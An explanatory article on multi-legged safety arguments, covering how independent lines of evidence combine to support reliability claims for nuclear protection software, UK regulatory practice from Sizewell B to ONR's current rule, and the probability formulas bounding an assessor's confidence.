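# Multi-legged safety arguments and the independence of their evidence

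## What a multi-legged safety argument is

A multi-legged safety argument supports one claim about a system's safety with two or more separate lines of reasoning, which engineers call legs, so that the claim still has support if one leg is flawed. British engineers and regulators have relied on such arguments for reactor protection software, defence equipment and air traffic systems. AI developers now also combine legs to argue that a model will not cause serious harm.

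A multi-legged argument is usually part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) take this definition from a published standard in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*. Safety cases for British nuclear plants traditionally contained several legs with different evidence, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group on the safety of computer systems. The group liked the practice but found it surprisingly hard to formalize.

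A reactor's protection system monitors the plant and has to shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. Because it seldom has to act, engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on to act. They might claim, for example, that the pfd of the system's software is below 1 in 1,000.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through two legs for this claim. For the testing leg, engineers run the software through simulated emergencies of the kind it will meet in service. If it handles 4,603 of them without a failure, they can claim a pfd better than 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The number comes from a short calculation. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 survives one demand with probability 0.999 and n independent demands with probability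 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 4,603; a worse system is less likely still to get through. (Strictly, this is the chance of a clean run given a bad system, and an assessor wants the chance of a bad system given a clean run. For someone who began by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the two figures come out almost the same.)

For the verification leg, engineers write a formal specification, which states mathematically what the software must do, and then prove that the program implements it. A successful proof supports the claim that the software contains no faults, or none of a certain class, which is a stronger claim than the tests support. Software with no faults at all has no software failures, so its pfd is certainly below 1 in 1,000.

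### The parts of a leg

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a leg as assumptions, evidence and reasoning that together allow an assessor to hold a claim with a certain level of confidence. Confidence is the probability the assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Confidence describes what somebody, perhaps a regulator, believes about the machine, whereas the pfd is a property of the machine itself. The same evidence can support different claims with different levels of confidence. By the arithmetic above, 4,603 clean demands give 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 but only about 37% in a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

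The testing leg can have too little evidence. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that supporting a pfd of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 failure-free demands. The test equipment for the Sizewell B power station's protection system needed about five minutes per test, so one such rig, running continuously, would take 16 days for the 4,603 demands and about 160 days for the 46,000. Testing to support a claim of 1 in a million would take more than forty years.

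Running the tests for longer doesn't make their assumptions more likely to hold. The tests assume that the simulator produces each type of emergency about as often as the real plant will, that the demands are statistically independent of one another, and that engineers can reliably tell a right response from a wrong one. Software testers call the method of judging responses an oracle. If the oracle is wrong about one type of emergency, the software can respond wrongly to that type in every test and still finish with a perfect record.

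The doubt in the verification leg has a different source, which is the assumption that the formal specification captures what the engineers need. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a correct proof as leaving no doubt if that assumption holds. The assumption is easy to get wrong, because somebody has to translate an informal understanding of the plant into logic, and the proof starts only after that translation.

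Reasoning can also fail, though Bloomfield and Littlewood set this possibility aside for simplicity. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code may measure how much of it their tests exercised. If they measured this on the source code, the conclusion may not hold for the executable code that the machine runs, however good the measurement was. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attach to each step of an argument a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the step is valid, and ask for support for that too.

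Collecting more evidence of the same kind can thus reduce one sort of doubt but not the other, which is the main reason for wanting a second leg. Tests that find no failures, when judged against the engineers' real requirements, make it more believable that the specification was right. An analysis of the code can in turn support a claim that would take too long to establish by testing alone.

### Arguments and barriers

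A second leg protects against believing a false claim, much as a second safety barrier, such as a back-up shutdown system, protects against an accident. Littlewood and colleagues compare legs to defence in depth, the practice of putting several protective systems between a fault and its consequences. Bloomfield and Littlewood liken a two-legged argument to a pair of shutdown channels, either of which can stop the reactor. Either leg can give grounds to reject the claim, so a false claim is accepted only when neither does.

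Adding a leg to the argument does not change the plant. If the system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 in 500, it remains 1 in 500 after the tests and the proof, until somebody acts on the results. The added leg changes the chance that a regulator licenses the system in the belief that its pfd is lower.

A plant can have two protection systems but only one weak argument that they are reliable enough. Suppose its designers install two different software systems, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and claim that both fail together only once in a million demands. That claim depends entirely on the assumption that the two fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of very high reliability on this basis "not believable", and suggest as a rule of thumb, drawn from experiments, that adding a second, different piece of software reduces the pfd by little more than a factor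 of ten. Conversely, a plant can have a single protection system and strong evidence for its pfd from both tests and proof. The regulator then has good grounds for believing the figure, but the plant has no back-up if that system fails in an emergency.

People also mistake independent assessment for a second leg. An independent assessor reviews the supplier's evidence, partly to catch blinkered thinking and partly because suppliers work more carefully when they know somebody will check. The evidence stays largely the same, so Littlewood and colleagues warn against counting the review as another leg. However, a thorough assessor has to run some analyses of his own, and these may produce enough new evidence to support a separate leg.

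### Four forms found in practice

Bloomfield and Littlewood found that two-legged arguments in real use varied widely in structure, and sorted them into four forms. One is the pairing already described, proof with statistical testing, which the UK's Defence Standard 00-55 recommended for safety-critical military software. Only the tests address the pfd directly; the proof supports the argument by aiming to show that the software has no faults, which is a stronger claim. A single test failure can refute that claim, and the assessor then has only the test evidence to rely on.

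Another form pairs evidence about how the developers built the system with an examination of the system itself. The process leg may include evidence about the maturity of the developer's organisation and the procedures its staff followed, while the product leg uses operational testing and static analysis (inspecting the code without running it). The British nuclear regulator's approach to Sizewell B had this form. Both legs require expert judgement, and the process leg is harder to quantify because good procedures do not imply any particular pfd. The legs interact here too, because an examiner who finds many faults in the finished code has reason to doubt that the process was as careful as claimed.

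The third form pairs an extensive primary leg with a simple second leg, whose only purpose is to make up for serious weaknesses in the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood's example is SW01, a British rule for air traffic software. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) explains why the draft rule called for a second argument at the higher of its five levels of assurance. One reason is that evidence from a single source may reach a limit. According to the paper, testing stops being convincing for systems meant to run longer than about 100,000 hours (some eleven years) between failures. The other is that the deeper and more rigorous an argument has to be, the more chances its makers have to miss something. The rule also required each argument to contain both "direct" evidence about the software and "backing" evidence that the direct evidence is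 trustworthy. Backing evidence, such as a check on the test equipment, strengthens the leg it belongs to but does not create a second one.

In the last form, separate teams of experts receive the same evidence and reach their conclusions without talking to each other. Each team constructs its own argument, so its work can count as a leg even though an independent review of the same evidence, which only checks an existing argument, does not. Littlewood and Wright find this arrangement plausible where hard evidence is scarce and much depends on judgement. The protection it offers is narrow, though. Two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in analysis, but if the test log they both received is wrong, both will probably reach wrong conclusions.

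Bloomfield and Littlewood concluded from this variety that there was no agreement on the best way to structure such arguments. The choice depends on which mistake the assessor wants to guard against, and an assessor who doesn't know where the primary leg is weak cannot design a simple second leg to cover that weakness.

### Legs for the whole claim and sub-claims for its parts

Most safety cases divide into branches, but most of these branches are not legs in the sense used here. Guiochet and colleagues distinguish "alternative" arguments, in which tests and formal verification each support the claim that a system is fit for use, from "complementary" ones, in which each premise covers part of the claim. An argument that a machine is safe because its makers have dealt with fire, electric shock and crushing is complementary, since even strong evidence about fire doesn't show that the machine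 is safe from electric shock.

A multi-legged argument and a chain of sub-claims look alike in diagrams, with a claim at the top and several boxes underneath, but confidence combines very differently in each. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example of a chain, from work by Barrett and colleagues, in which the claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. For this to happen, monitoring has to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, staff have to revise the safety case within five days of that, and the operator has to take the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, each on the condition that the earlier steps had succeeded. All three must succeed, so confidence in the whole claim is the product, about 22%, which is lower than for any single step. Adding a sub-claim to such a chain adds another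 way for it to fail, whereas adding a leg that supports the whole claim normally gives an assessor more reason to believe it.

When sub-claims cover separate hazards, again no branch can substitute for another, and Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. If 60% of the concern lies with one hazard, 30% with another and 10% with everything else, and confidence in their treatment is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, overall confidence is 90.5%.

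Researchers disagree somewhat over whether even a true leg can stand in for another. Guiochet and colleagues reason that if an assessor has no confidence in the tests, the verification still gives some confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the reading "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". They hold that each leg removes some of the concerns about the claim, and that an assessor should accept the claim only after finding both legs sound. The disagreement looks smaller when one considers why the tests give no confidence. If nobody ran them, or the records are lost, the verification supports the claim as much as it did before. If the software failed them, relying on the verification would mean ignoring the most informative evidence available.

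### What independence means here

Bloomfield and Littlewood start from a simple definition, in which two legs are independent if their combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts. Two independent legs that each give 90% confidence would together leave 1% doubt (10% of 10%), and so give 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider such independence unlikely in practice.

The results of two good legs should agree because both bear on the same fact. A sound system should pass both, and a faulty one should tend to fail both. If the test results did not help predict the verification result, one would suspect that at least one of them had little to do with the quality of the software. The independence that matters for safety is independence of errors, which means that learning one leg has misled the assessor does not make it more likely that the other has.

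In probability theory, this is called conditional independence. Two results A and B are conditionally independent given a fact S if, once S is known, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S).

Imagine 1,000 protection systems, of which 900 meet the claim and 100 do not. The good ones always pass both legs, and each leg wrongly passes 10 of the bad ones. The legs may divide up the 100 bad systems in either of these ways:

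| Bad systems | Legs err independently | Legs err together |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by both legs | 81 | 90 |
| Rejected by testing only | 9 | 0 |
| Rejected by verification only | 9 | 0 |
| Passed by both legs | 1 | 10 |

In the middle column the results are still strongly linked. Of all 1,000 systems, 91% pass verification, compared with 99% of those that pass testing. But a bad system that passes testing has the same 10% chance of passing verification as any other bad system. Of the 901 systems that pass both legs, 900 are good, compared with 900 of the 910 that pass testing.

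The right-hand column could arise if the specification left out one type of emergency and the engineers used it for both the proof and the oracle. Each leg alone is as good as before, but the second now adds nothing, because the same ten bad systems pass both. Nobody could tell this from the pass rate of either leg.

The example treats all bad systems as alike, but real ones differ in how often they fail. Littlewood and Wright's model allows for this. In it, the test and verification results are independent once one knows whether the specification is correct and what the system's exact pfd is. Knowing only that the pfd is worse than 1 in 1,000 is not enough. A system that fails once in ten demands has practically no chance of passing 4,603 tests without a failure, while one that fails once in 900, and so narrowly misses the claim, passes about six times in a thousand. A bad system that has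 passed the tests is therefore probably only slightly bad, with faults so few or so rarely triggered that the verifiers may well pass it too.

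## The two-legged rule in UK nuclear licensing

British nuclear regulators first asked for two-legged arguments about software when they licensed Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast that started up in the mid-1990s. Its design relied mainly on a computer to shut the reactor down in an emergency. Nobody had an accepted way to work out how often such a computer would fail, so the regulators wanted to know both how the supplier had made the software and what independent examiners found in it. The current British rule for computer-based safety systems at nuclear sites has the same structure.

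### The Primary Protection System

*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes the plant's two protection systems. Both shut the reactor down if measurements go outside set limits. The Primary Protection System runs on computers and covers every fault in the plant's design basis, the list of faults the plant must withstand. It has four channels and acts when at least two agree that a shutdown is needed, so one broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

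The channels monitor quantities such as the flow of neutrons in the core and the temperature of the cooling water. When two channels vote for a shutdown, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, and the system starts the pumps and moves the valves that keep the core cool. None of these functions is very complicated, but Welbourne estimates in *Safety critical software in process control and nuclear power* that representing them all for a reactor of this type takes about 80 conventional logic diagrams. Some functions work better with continuous calculation, which is one reason to use a computer. Wilson gives examples in *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, including the heat produced per metre of fuel rod and the margin before steam begins to insulate the fuel from the water.

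Engineers can estimate the reliability of simple hardware from records of how often its parts break. Parts break more or less at random, so four channels seldom break at once. A program doesn't wear out, but it fails when its inputs trigger a mistake in its code. If four channels run the same program on the same inputs, all four fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Daly and Orme (1992), who report the reliability assessments of both Sizewell systems, found that common-mode failures, rather than random breakages, limited the reliability that could be claimed for them.

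Software is also difficult to test because a program that responds correctly at one temperature may fail at half a degree higher, whereas a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. Littlewood and colleagues, whose study group had help from two of the regulator's inspectors, reported that the official position in 1998 was that no analysis could predict whether a software-based design would meet its reliability target, and that no testing method was well enough proven to settle the question by itself.

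### A procedure borrowed from pressure vessels

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the regulator before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), had met a similar problem with reactor pressure vessels, the steel shells that enclose the core. A plant has one vessel with no back-up, and there are too few data on failures to calculate a rate. In the 1992 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles, the NII therefore asked for "several related but independent arguments" for these vessels. These included proven materials, high standards of manufacture, inspections able to find small cracks, and evidence that the vessel would leak noticeably before it burst.

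Operators had to use this "special case procedure" for computerised safety systems too, because the usual methods of reliability assessment did not work for them. The NII specified four elements for software:

- thorough use of accepted standards for developing safety-critical software;
- an adequate quality assurance programme;
- complete checking of the finished software, preferably by different methods, by a team independent of the suppliers;
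- a comprehensive and independently assessed programme of tests that covers every function and demonstrates the system's reliability.

Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, explain from the regulator's side how the NII applied the procedure to the Primary Protection System. They were the two inspectors who later assisted the study group.

The American company Westinghouse supplied the software, the plant's operator, Nuclear Electric, had to make the case for it, and the NII had to judge that case. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the NII would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until it had assessed the protection systems. A written answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* adds that the NII had published its requirements for the software and would not consent to its use until Nuclear Electric had produced an acceptable safety case.

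### What went into each leg

For the production leg, Littlewood and colleagues list what the NII typically sought. The developers should have followed IEC 880, the 1986 international standard for software in nuclear safety systems, under a proper quality assurance plan. They should be able to trace every feature of the design back to a requirement, and if they added a function during development, they had to add it to the requirements too. The NII also expected a sound procedure for later modifications, since even a small change to a program can have large effects.

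The other leg was an examination of the finished product. Welbourne, whose company helped to review the software, describes the main checks. Examiners reviewed the documents and the code, and analysed the code without running it. They then compared the source code, which programmers write, with the target code, the machine instructions that the computer executes. An error in the compiler, which translates source code into target code, could introduce a fault even if the source code was perfect, and reading the source would not reveal it.

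The examiners also ran the system on a test harness, equipment that feeds artificial signals to the computer and records its responses. They used random "trajectories", which represent how plant measurements change during an emergency, such as pressure falling while temperature rises. These tests exercise the hardware and software together and can expose timing faults that are hard to find in a paper review.

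Welbourne writes that the British regulators had learned from military projects and from Canada. At the Darlington plant near Toronto, the Canadian regulators decided to apply IEC 880 when the protection software was already well advanced, and the extra analysis took a great deal of effort. The analysis at Sizewell also took a lot of work, about 250 person-years for some 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and colleagues call the recent British experience "very expensive" for the "rather modest integrity that was accepted", and report that industry hoped to cut such costs by orders of magnitude within five years.

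Welbourne describes the checks and gives their cost, but doesn't say how many faults they uncovered. The NII had refused to consent without an acceptable case, so its decision to let the plant operate is the strongest public sign of the outcome. Some outsiders were not reassured beforehand. The British Computer Society wrote an open letter with suggestions about the system, and a minister's answer in Hansard (1993) gives the NII's view that the letter raised no new safety issues.

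Welbourne mentions informal reports that, in high-integrity software in general, roughly as many of the defects found after entry into service come from wrong requirements as from wrong implementation. If that is right, comparing source with target code protects against only some of the faults that matter, because a compiler can correctly translate code that implements a wrong requirement.

### The figure for the computer

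Welbourne uses round numbers to explain why Sizewell B's designers needed a very low overall pfd. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. Regulators typically want radioactive releases to occur less than about once in a million years. Protection against a fault that happens ten times a year must therefore fail no more than once in 10 million demands.

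ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that British inspectors now use, gives the same figure as the combined requirement for the two Sizewell systems. It was "typically" made up of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. The computer-based primary system therefore had the easier target, which fits the study group's remark about modest integrity.

The secondary system uses established British technology with no computer and, according to Hansard (1989), covers only "the less unlikely faults". This is enough because rarer faults need less protection. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the two coincide once in 10 million years, even without a secondary system.

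Multiplying these two figures assumes that the systems fail independently. ONR notes that the justification at Sizewell relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. If it had been a second computer, its programmers might have made mistakes similar to those in the first. The secondary system is a barrier and adds no evidence about the software, but it greatly reduced what the two legs of the software argument had to prove.

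### The present rule

The rule now in force is principle ESS.27 of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. Inspectors apply it using the guide, NS-TAST-GD-046. Its Issue 7 appeared in December 2023 with no technical changes and is due for review in December 2026. An earlier issue, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), already had "multi legged procedure" and "production excellence" among its keywords.

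ESS.27 applies where the reliability of a safety system depends significantly on software. An operator who claims a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 0.3 for a computer-based system has to justify it, normally by following the two-legged procedure. The threshold covers even modest reliability claims, since a system with a pfd of 0.3 fails on nearly one demand in three. ONR chose 0.3 so that claims of around 0.1 would clearly fall under the rule.

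Operators might try to get round the rule by combining several weak systems. Four systems with a pfd of 0.1 each would have a combined pfd of 0.0001 if they failed independently. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of this, and to accept a combined pfd no lower than about 0.1 for all the low-integrity systems in one sequence of faults. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), written by regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, also rules out combining weak systems in this way.

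The production excellence leg requires the operator to show that the supplier worked to high standards from the first specification to the commissioned system. The developers must have followed current standards for safety software, under a modern quality management system, and tested every function. Before the system goes to the site, people who took no part in specifying or designing it carry out verification and validation. Verification means checking that each phase meets the requirements from the phase before, and need not involve formal proof. Validation means testing the whole system against its requirements. Once the system is in place, a demonstration shows that it works with the plant. The people who devise this demonstration must not have specified, designed or made the system. For a reactor safety system of the highest class, ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long to test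 on site before active commissioning.

Assessors often find gaps in the production record, especially for equipment that was on the market before it was considered for use in a reactor. The operator must then carry out compensating activities, which is further work aimed at the specific gap. For example, if a manufacturer kept poor records of its tests on one module, the operator might test that module again. This work counts towards the production leg, so the operator may not also count it as independent confidence-building. If engineers use static analysis to fill a gap in production, the independent team must do something sufficiently different, though static analysis with another tool can be enough.

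For the independent confidence-building measures, a team independent of the suppliers examines the final product. It searches the software for faults, checks the design and production processes, and assesses the whole programme of tests. Wherever reasonably practicable, it uses different methods from the suppliers'. For the most important systems, a further group, independent of that team, judges whether the team chose an adequate combination of measures.

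The examination normally waits until the manufacturer has finished its own testing and the operator has finished any compensating work, so that any faults found are ones missed during production. Examiners learn little from faults in a half-finished program, because the developers might still have caught them.

Much of this leg consists of reviewing the supplier's work, and new evidence comes mainly from the search of the finished software. Operators may find this search the hardest part to arrange, since static analysis needs the source code and the manufacturer of a commercial device may not want to share it. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the code for systems of every class, and to explain why if they can't.

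How much an operator has to do depends on the importance of the system:

| Safety class | Claim normally accepted (pfd) | Best claim with a stronger case (pfd) | Examples of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Also boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Also the flow of control and data through the program |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Design review |

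For a class 3 system with a claim of only 0.1, published information from an accredited test house may be enough to support the production leg. To claim 0.01 for the same system, an operator might apply everything expected at that level and some of the techniques for the level above.

ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it accepts that improvements in software engineering could justify a lower figure. The international task force takes nearly the same position and wants regulators to treat claims below 0.0001 with "extreme caution".

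### The 46,000 tests

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, and quotes about 46,000 failure-free tests for a claim of 0.0001 at 99% confidence. The calculation is the earlier one for 1 in 1,000 in general form. A system whose pfd is p survives n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the pfd is better than p, engineers need enough tests that a system exactly at p would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

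(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.0001 and C = 0.99, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999), or 46,050, which the task force rounds to about 50,000. At 50% confidence it gives 6,932, which ONR rounds to about 7,000.

Engineers who model the risk of a whole plant normally work with best estimates, so 50% confidence may be appropriate for them. To justify the system itself, the operator needs between 95% and 99%. At Darlington, engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns in random tests. If the test cases were representative, the formula gives more than 99.99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, but only 63% confidence that it is below 0.0001.

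A system whose pfd is exactly the claimed 0.0001 has only a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests. For a 90% chance, it needs a pfd of about 1 in 440,000. An operator who commits to such a campaign is therefore relying on the software being far better than the claim. After a failure, engineers have to correct the software and test the new version, because the earlier successes came from the old one.

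ONR also requires every test to start with the system in an identical state and to use the configuration that the plant will use. The method suits only systems that respond to demands, such as protection systems, and not those that control the plant continuously. Manufacturers seldom do such testing on their own initiative, so the team responsible for the independent leg more often does it. If a manufacturer has already done it, the independent team assesses the tests and need not repeat them. Both legs then depend on the same results, and any error in the method of judging those results affects both.

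### How the legs affect each other

If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR expects inspectors to doubt the production process as well, because the team has only sampled the developers' mistakes. If it finds ten faults of one kind in the modules it examined most closely, there are probably more elsewhere. As well as correcting the faults, the operator has to re-examine production thoroughly enough to establish that similar errors have not arisen in other places, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system does its job. ONR leaves the inspector to judge how many faults are significant.

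Strength in one leg can also reduce what the regulator asks of the other, although "both legs need to be sound". An operator with an excellent development record may be able to do somewhat less independent analysis, but cannot leave it out. Similarly, a long run of successful tests cannot make up for undisciplined development. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view, that an assessor should not accept a claim on one leg while doubting the other.

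These two provisions conflict to some extent. The independent checks are the main way to discover that production was worse than it looked. If an inspector relaxes them because production looks excellent, the inspector has fewer chances to find out that it wasn't. The arrangement is safest when the inspector's good opinion of production rests on stronger evidence than the supplier's own paperwork.

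### Later reactors

The regulator has continued to apply the lesson of Sizewell's secondary system. The EPR, the French design under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, relies on several computer-based systems for control and protection. During the regulator's assessment, the design's developers added a non-computerised safety system. According to ONR, before the regulator would agree to safety-related construction, the developers still had to demonstrate that the new system was diverse from the computers and justify revised reliability figures for the protection systems, separately and in combination.

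The risk analysis for another design, Westinghouse's AP1000, went beyond what the regulator accepts for a single system. It used a figure of about 1 in 100,000 for common-mode failures of the protection software, a tenth of the regulator's cut-off. ONR asked for a study of whether the plant had any margin for a higher figure.

Other countries have been more willing to rely on two computer systems together. Welbourne understood that Darlington's operators claimed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 10,000 for each of two computer-based shutdown systems and treated them as independent. In France, the operator of a series of large reactors claimed the same pfd for its main computer system and 1 in 100 for a separate computer-based system that supported it. In Britain, ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. Where a safety function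 needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000, ONR normally expects the second system to use simple hardware, though it may accept two different computer systems as a special case.

### Two other British rules

The Ministry of Defence was drafting Defence Standard 00-55 while engineers were still designing Sizewell B. In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that the electricity board could decide whether to use the standard, and that the NII would consider the decision as part of the safety case. The standard pairs formal proof with statistical testing, so its legs differ in the kind of evidence they contain, whereas the legs in ESS.27 differ mainly in who produces the evidence and at what stage. An operator can use both proof and statistical tests under ESS.27, and can put either of them in either leg.

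SW01, the Civil Aviation Authority's rule for air traffic software, required a second argument only at its higher levels of assurance, and that argument could be simple. ONR wants both legs for any claim below about 0.3 and adjusts their depth. The aviation approach costs less for minor systems, but the nuclear approach gives an inspector some independent view of the product in every case.

Neither leg of ESS.27 has to produce a pfd. Statistical testing produces one, but it is recommended rather than required, and ONR wants the case for software to rest primarily on qualitative evidence. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported a similar consensus among the British, American, French and Canadian regulators, who had met about ten times since 1992 to compare their methods. An operator who has used the techniques appropriate to class 1, and whose independent team has found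 nothing serious, may claim a pfd of 0.0001 because inspectors judge that such a case justifies it, not because anyone has calculated the figure from the two legs.

The international task force warns that engineers using this kind of argument may collect evidence "in different and orthogonal directions" and still fail to establish that the system has the claimed property, if the pieces of evidence remain unrelated. It recommends connecting each item of evidence to a specific claim and agreeing on those connections with the regulator at the start of the project.

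## How much confidence a second leg adds

British inspectors do not calculate how much confidence a second leg adds, but Bloomfield and Littlewood worked out formulas for doing so. The formulas need only a few probabilities, and the result depends heavily on one of them, the probability that both legs' assumptions are false.

### The limit of a single leg

A favourable leg can mislead an assessor in two ways. Its assumption may be false, with probability p, the assumption doubt. (Here p no longer stands for a pfd, as it did in the testing formula for nuclear software.) Or the assumption may hold but the claim may still be false, because the evidence was too weak to reveal the problem. The probability of this is the evidence doubt, α. For example, after 4,603 failure-free demands, α is 1% for the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

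Bloomfield and Littlewood take the worst view of a false assumption and suppose that the claim is then false too. The assumption holds with probability 1 − p, which leaves a doubt of α, and fails with probability p, which leaves no confidence at all. Therefore

doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

If α and p are both 0.1, doubt is at most 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, and confidence is at least 81%.

More testing reduces α but leaves p where it was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the oracle is wrong or that the simulated emergencies do not represent the real ones. For a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

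| Failure-free demands | Evidence doubt (α) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 0.1 | 81% |
| 4,603 | 0.01 | 89.1% |
| 6,905 | 0.001 | 89.9% |

No number of further demands can raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%. The effect is just as strong when the doubts are small. If α and p are both 1%, total doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt calculated from the test statistics alone.

The worst-case view makes this limit stricter than necessary, because the software can still be good when the oracle is wrong. If an assessor gave the claim an even chance of being true in that case, the limit would be 95%, and no amount of testing would raise it. The formula also keeps p fixed as the results come in, whereas in Littlewood and Wright's more detailed model the results can change the doubt about an assumption.

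### From doubt to the chance of failure

The remaining doubt matters because the risk analysis of a whole plant needs a figure for each system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how this problem arose at Sizewell B. The computer-based protection system originally needed a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, and the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review of the wider safety case. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

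Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, examined how much confidence this reasoning requires. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is below y, and is not prepared to say anything more. The worst situation that fits this belief is a pfd of practically y with probability 1 − x, and a system that fails every time with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

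(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, x is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.0101. The assessor can be sure only that the system fails less than about once in 99 demands, which is about a hundred times the claimed rate. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. To guarantee 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence in a pfd lower than 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did.

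The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails. If an assessor who is 99% confident that the chance of failure is at most 0.0001 could also rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the bound would fall to about 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit on the assessor's error but consider it harder to defend.

Doubt also raised the figure in an experiment that did not use the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system over four rounds, with extra information and finally a discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 0.01, yet its judgements gave an average pfd of 0.01, because a small probability of a very bad system can contribute more to the average than a large probability of a good one.

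A few tests can rule out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues start with 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, for which the bound is about 0.0105. After 50 failure-free demands, the bound falls to 0.000573. But this calculation assumes that the oracle is perfect and the demands are representative. An assessor who doubts those assumptions needs evidence that does not depend on them.

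### Two testing legs

Suppose engineers run two test campaigns with different simulators and different oracles. Both campaigns have evidence doubt α and assumption doubt p. The joint assumption doubt, r, is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false.

How much better are two valid legs than one? Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously suppose that they are no better. The doubt is then α as long as at least one leg rests on true assumptions, which has probability 1 − r. If neither does, they again treat the claim as false. The two-leg bound is therefore

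doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r.

This is the single-leg formula with r in place of p. The second leg removes a doubt of (1 − α)(p − r), so it helps only to the extent that r is smaller than p. With α and p both at 0.1, where one leg gives 81%, the results are:

| Joint assumption doubt (r) | Chance that the second leg's assumptions are false if the first's are | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 81% |
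| 0.05 | 50% | 85.5% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 89.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 90% |

Independent assumptions would give r = p² = 0.01. At r = 0.1 the assumptions always fail together, and the second campaign adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood's first derivation of this bound is flawed because they call the assumptions "mutually exclusive" and set the probability that both are true to zero. Let q be the probability that only the first leg's assumptions are false, and also the probability that only the second's are. Then 2q + r = 1, and the assumption doubt of each leg is p = q + r = (1 + r)/2. This is at least one half, but their example uses 0.1. With r = 0.05, p would be 0.525 and a single leg would give about 43% confidence, not 81%. The bound is still sound, because it follows from the cautious premise about two valid legs even if the assumptions are not mutually exclusive. They state that premise when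 they treat independent assumptions separately, where they get the same 89.1%.

The premise may be too cautious, since two valid campaigns contain more evidence than one. Bloomfield and Littlewood also consider the opposite extreme, treating the claim as certain if both legs are valid, which they call "perhaps unrealistically optimistic". Confidence with independent assumptions then rises to 97.2%. Even an assessor who knew r exactly would therefore have to choose a value between 89.1% and 97.2%, depending on how much the evidence from one campaign adds to the evidence from the other.

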